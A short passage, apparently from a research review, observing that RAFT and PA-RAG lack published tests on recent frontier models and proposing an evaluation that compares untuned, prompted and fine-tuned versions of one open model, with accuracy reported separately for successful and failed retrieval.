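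There appears to be no published test of RAFT or either PA-RAG on a frontier model of 2025 or 2026, and none that compares such training with careful prompting of the same model. Li and colleagues used KAFT to train PaLM, which has 540 billion weights but dates from 2022. A useful test would compare one large open model when untuned, when prompted with several sets of instructions, and when trained, using real questions about documents both inside and outside the training set. It would also have to report accuracy separately for successful and failed retrieval.
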